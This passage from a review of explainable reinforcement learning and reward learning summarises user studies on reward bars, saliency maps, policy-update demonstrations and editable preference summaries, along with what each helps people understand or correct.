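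demonstration score = 1 − (best reward − person's reward) / (best reward − worst reward)

If the best path earns 8 points, the worst earns −2 and the person's path earns 6, the score is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

The analysis covered 45 people. Where the rewards were scattered at random, the map's error correlated at −0.83 with the ranking score and −0.68 with the demonstration score. Where the reward fell off smoothly around one square, the correlations were −0.97 and −0.63. Workload was significantly higher with more detailed maps in the random grid (0.53) but not in the smooth one (0.23).

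A correlation of −0.97 mostly shows that people can read a heat map, since anyone who reads an inaccurate map correctly will give an inaccurate ranking. Planning with the information is harder. In a second experiment, the reward depended on colour, and people had to plan a route to collect valuable samples. More accurate explanations still went with better rankings, but not with significantly better routes. Similarly, when Sanneman statistically analysed measures of how well a person's reward matches an agent's in *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), the measures fell into two groups, one about features and weights and the other about behaviour.

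In the grid and colour experiments, people learned a reward and then acted on it themselves. They did not explain anything about a trained agent. The Pong and Atari tests showed that a trained agent may act in ways that do not follow its reward, so knowing the reward would not be enough to predict what the agent does.

### Watching a trained agent

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested explanations of an agent that had learned a simple strategy game. At each decision, the agent attacked one of four objects on the map. It had learned six separate values for every possible attack, such as the points it expected from damaging enemy forts and the points it expected to lose by damaging friendly ones. It chose the attack with the highest total:

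Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

A chart of these six values, called *reward bars*, shows exactly which numbers the agent compared. The researchers also made saliency maps for each value by altering objects, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and recording how much the value changed.

None of the 124 participants was majoring in computer science or had taken an AI course. One group saw only the agent's moves and the score, and the other groups also saw the saliency maps, the reward bars or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's attack before they saw its move and any explanation. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct ideas.

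People who saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). The reported statistics imply that the explanations accounted for about 12% of the variation in these two groups' scores. Across all participants, seeing the reward bars accounted for about 5% (p = 0.012) and seeing the saliency maps for about 2% (p = 0.086).

Predictions did not show the same benefit. No group got better over the 14 decisions. At four decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations already predicted the attack correctly. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better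 than guessing.

The reward bars did help some people find a fault that was not visible in the agent's moves. The agent predicted heavy penalties for attacking its own side, although it never did so when it had another option. It had sometimes made such attacks at random during training, and its predictions still included the penalties. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the reward bars.

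Saliency maps alone have a mixed record. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pac-Man agent's moves equally well from maps of the important objects and from plain screenshots. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that the maps helped people notice some of the features an image classifier responds to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

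*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) reported a better result on a different question. People watched two agents play Breakout, one of which relied on extra "hint" pixels that the researchers had added to the screen. Without saliency maps, 67.7% thought this agent mainly used the ball. With the maps, 67.7% correctly named the hint pixels, and 58.1% judged the other agent to have the more robust strategy. Participants always watched the videos without maps first, so a second viewing may have helped a little, but it is unlikely to explain why so many changed their answer to the hint pixels.

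These results probably differ because people could spot the dependence on hint pixels just by knowing where the agent's network was sensitive. To predict a move, they also needed to know how the agent would respond to what was there, which a heat map doesn't show. A *counterfactual* explanation, which describes what would have to change for the agent to act differently, gives some of that information. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which compared several types of explanation in human-agent teamwork, reports benefits from counterfactuals and shortcomings in confidence scores. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, notes that counterfactual methods are still under-represented.

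### Noticing when feedback has made the agent worse

People who correct an agent need to know whether the correction worked. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this with 280 people and an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid with lava. Participants knew how many points each ball was worth and the penalty for lava. In each of five rounds, they marked the moves they disagreed with and suggested better ones. The program then picked whichever of a few ready-made policies best matched all their corrections so far.

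One group only received a notice that the agent had changed. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. One of these groups saw the policies on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

Updates often made the agent worse. Among people who were only notified of updates and had to accept them all, 65% of updates improved the agent's average score over 18 boards. People who saw the most revealing board rejected 72.7% of the updates that were harmful by this standard, while people who saw the board they had just corrected rejected only 42.0%. The second group was better at judging the board they had corrected, where they recognised 89.8% of improvements, against 77.7% for the group that saw the most revealing board.

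Satisfaction did not reflect this difference. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.98 for the corrected board, 4.90 for the most revealing board and 4.61 for a random one, with no significant differences. People who saw the corrected board agreed more strongly that the demonstrations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55). They were probably right, but they could not tell from this whether the agent had improved elsewhere.

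At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a game for a bonus. People who had seen the most revealing boards chose the agent significantly more often than people who had seen random ones, but not significantly more often than the other two groups. This was also the only group in which people who chose the agent had better agents than people who did not. That difference is stronger evidence of well-placed trust than how often they chose the agent.

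These demonstrations named no features, so they are a baseline that explanations in terms of features should have to beat. The researchers used the true reward to find the most revealing board. A household robot that is still learning someone's reward couldn't do this, and could only look for scenes in which its old and new policies behave differently.

### Letting people edit what a model has inferred

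A person who can read a model's inferences could correct them directly. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas tested this in *From Weights to Words* (2026), using choices between films and between actions in moral dilemmas. A text-embedding model represents each option as 4,096 unnamed numbers. Their method starts with reasons people might have for choosing and uses them to find named dimensions within those numbers.

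A language model receives pairs of options and lists reasons for choosing each one. It condenses these reasons into a few dimensions, such as "emotional depth" or "action intensity", and describes the low and high end of each. It then compares many pairs of options, judging which one ranks higher on a given dimension, and the Bradley-Terry model turns these judgements into a score for every option. Finally, a regression finds the direction in the 4,096 numbers that best reproduces those scores. Movva and colleagues instead extracted differences between answers first and named them afterwards.

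Each choice then reduces to ten numbers, the differences between the two options along ten named directions. The learner looks for the ten weights that give the smallest total of three penalties:

- The first penalty is high if the weights make the person's actual choices improbable under the Bradley-Terry model.
- The second grows with the squared size of the weights.
- The third grows with the squared distance between the weights and those that the person's edits suggest.

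After each choice, participants edit statements about their preferences, such as "You love action intensity". The program picks the three dimensions on which the two options differ most, relative to each dimension's usual range, and words each statement according to the size of the difference. Some participants could affirm or remove each statement, while others could change its level on a five-step scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

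Suppose someone chooses the film with more action three times, and the statements about action correspond to values of 1.0, 0.4 and 1.0. If the person affirms all three statements, the average is 0.8. If they remove the first because they chose that film for its humour, its value counts as zero and the average falls to 0.47. The program rescales these averages to match the overall size of the weights it learned from choices alone, then uses them in the third penalty. Affirming every statement gives the program almost no new information, because the averages then repeat what the choices already show.

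The two preregistered experiments had 450 participants for dilemmas and 449 for films, each of whom made 20 choices. The researchers measured accuracy by predicting each choice from the person's other choices. In the group that saw no statements, they compared the named directions with ten random ones. In the other two groups, they compared a model that used both the choices and the edits with one that used the same named directions but only the choices. Participants in these two groups also saw each model's summary of their preferences and said which summary they preferred, on a six-point scale where positive numbers favour the model with edits.

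| Comparison | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, films | Preferred summary, dilemmas | Preferred summary, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named directions against random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points | not reported | not reported |
| Affirming or removing statements against choices only | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Choosing a level against choices only | +2.3 points | +2.6 points | +0.64 | +1.37 |

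Random directions are a weak baseline, so the researchers also compared the named directions with the ten unnamed directions along which the options vary most. The named directions predicted better on dilemmas and about equally well on films. For films, the gain over random directions therefore probably has little to do with the names. The names matter because people can read and edit them, and using them does not seem to reduce accuracy.

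The edits helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and their advantage had largely disappeared by the twentieth choice. This is encouraging for robot learning, where there are often only a few demonstrations.

### Preferring a summary that predicts no better

People who affirmed or removed statements about films clearly preferred the resulting summaries. They also rated the model's predictions 0.70 points more accurate, although their edits had not improved its accuracy.

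The mismatch is larger than the table suggests. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the table's accuracy gains with settings they tuned afterwards on other participants' data. The summaries that people judged came from settings fixed before the experiment, which gave the edits more influence. With these settings, the edits improved accuracy for films by 0.1 points in one group and 0.5 in the other, and neither gain was significant. For dilemmas, the gains were 1.8 points for affirming or removing and 1.1 for choosing a level, and only the first was significant. Participants in all four groups still preferred the summaries based on their edits.

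One likely reason is that the summaries repeated statements the participants had approved a few minutes earlier. People in other experiments have fluently justified choices they never made, so recognising oneself in a description is weak evidence that it is correct. Participants also rated only one prediction from each model, which gave them little chance to find out which model was better.

Predicting choices is also an imperfect standard. Someone may often pick action films but wish they gave more weight to emotional depth, just as a person may care about the laptop but neglect it while guiding the arm. An edit that brings the weights closer to what they value could still make the model worse at predicting their next choice. The experiments cannot distinguish such an edit from a mistake that flatters the user. Developers who ask users whether a preference profile looks right therefore learn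 whether users endorse it, but they need separate evidence that it is accurate.

### Explaining doubt and explaining a decision

The sentence "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" explains what a robot has failed to learn about a person, while "The arm swung wide because of the laptop" explains what its policy did. Both explanations name the same feature, but people can use them differently.

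The person may well have the information needed to respond to the first sentence. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) proposed that people would teach more efficiently if they could see the gaps in a robot's understanding of their reward. If the robot names a feature it has already learned well, the extra lesson is mostly wasted. The second sentence concerns the robot's inner workings, which the person can't check without experiments. If the arm was actually avoiding the apple, the person may direct their corrections at the laptop while the detour continues.

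The evidence favours helping people correct an agent by explaining what it is unsure about or has inferred. In the robot studies that named neglected features, the learned reward improved, though only slightly when people gave new demonstrations. In *From Weights to Words*, showing people what the model had inferred about them improved the model's predictions in three of four groups, at least with tuned settings. Explanations of an agent's decisions have mainly helped people describe the agent or spot a shortcut that researchers had planted. They have done little to help people predict its next move. Atrey and colleagues also raised doubts about whether saliency maps, one type of these explanations, are faithful. Beylier and colleagues describe earlier uses of the maps in reinforcement learning as mainly exploratory.

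None of these studies tested both kinds of explanation on the same task. In the robot study by Merker and colleagues, some participants watched the robot move before they taught it, but none heard why it moved as it did.

An explanation of what a robot is uncertain about leaves out its confident mistakes. If the robot has wrongly become sure that the laptop doesn't matter, its owner would have to see it move in a scene where the mistake affects its behavior to notice the problem. In the grid experiment, people often missed harmful changes when they saw only the board they had just corrected.
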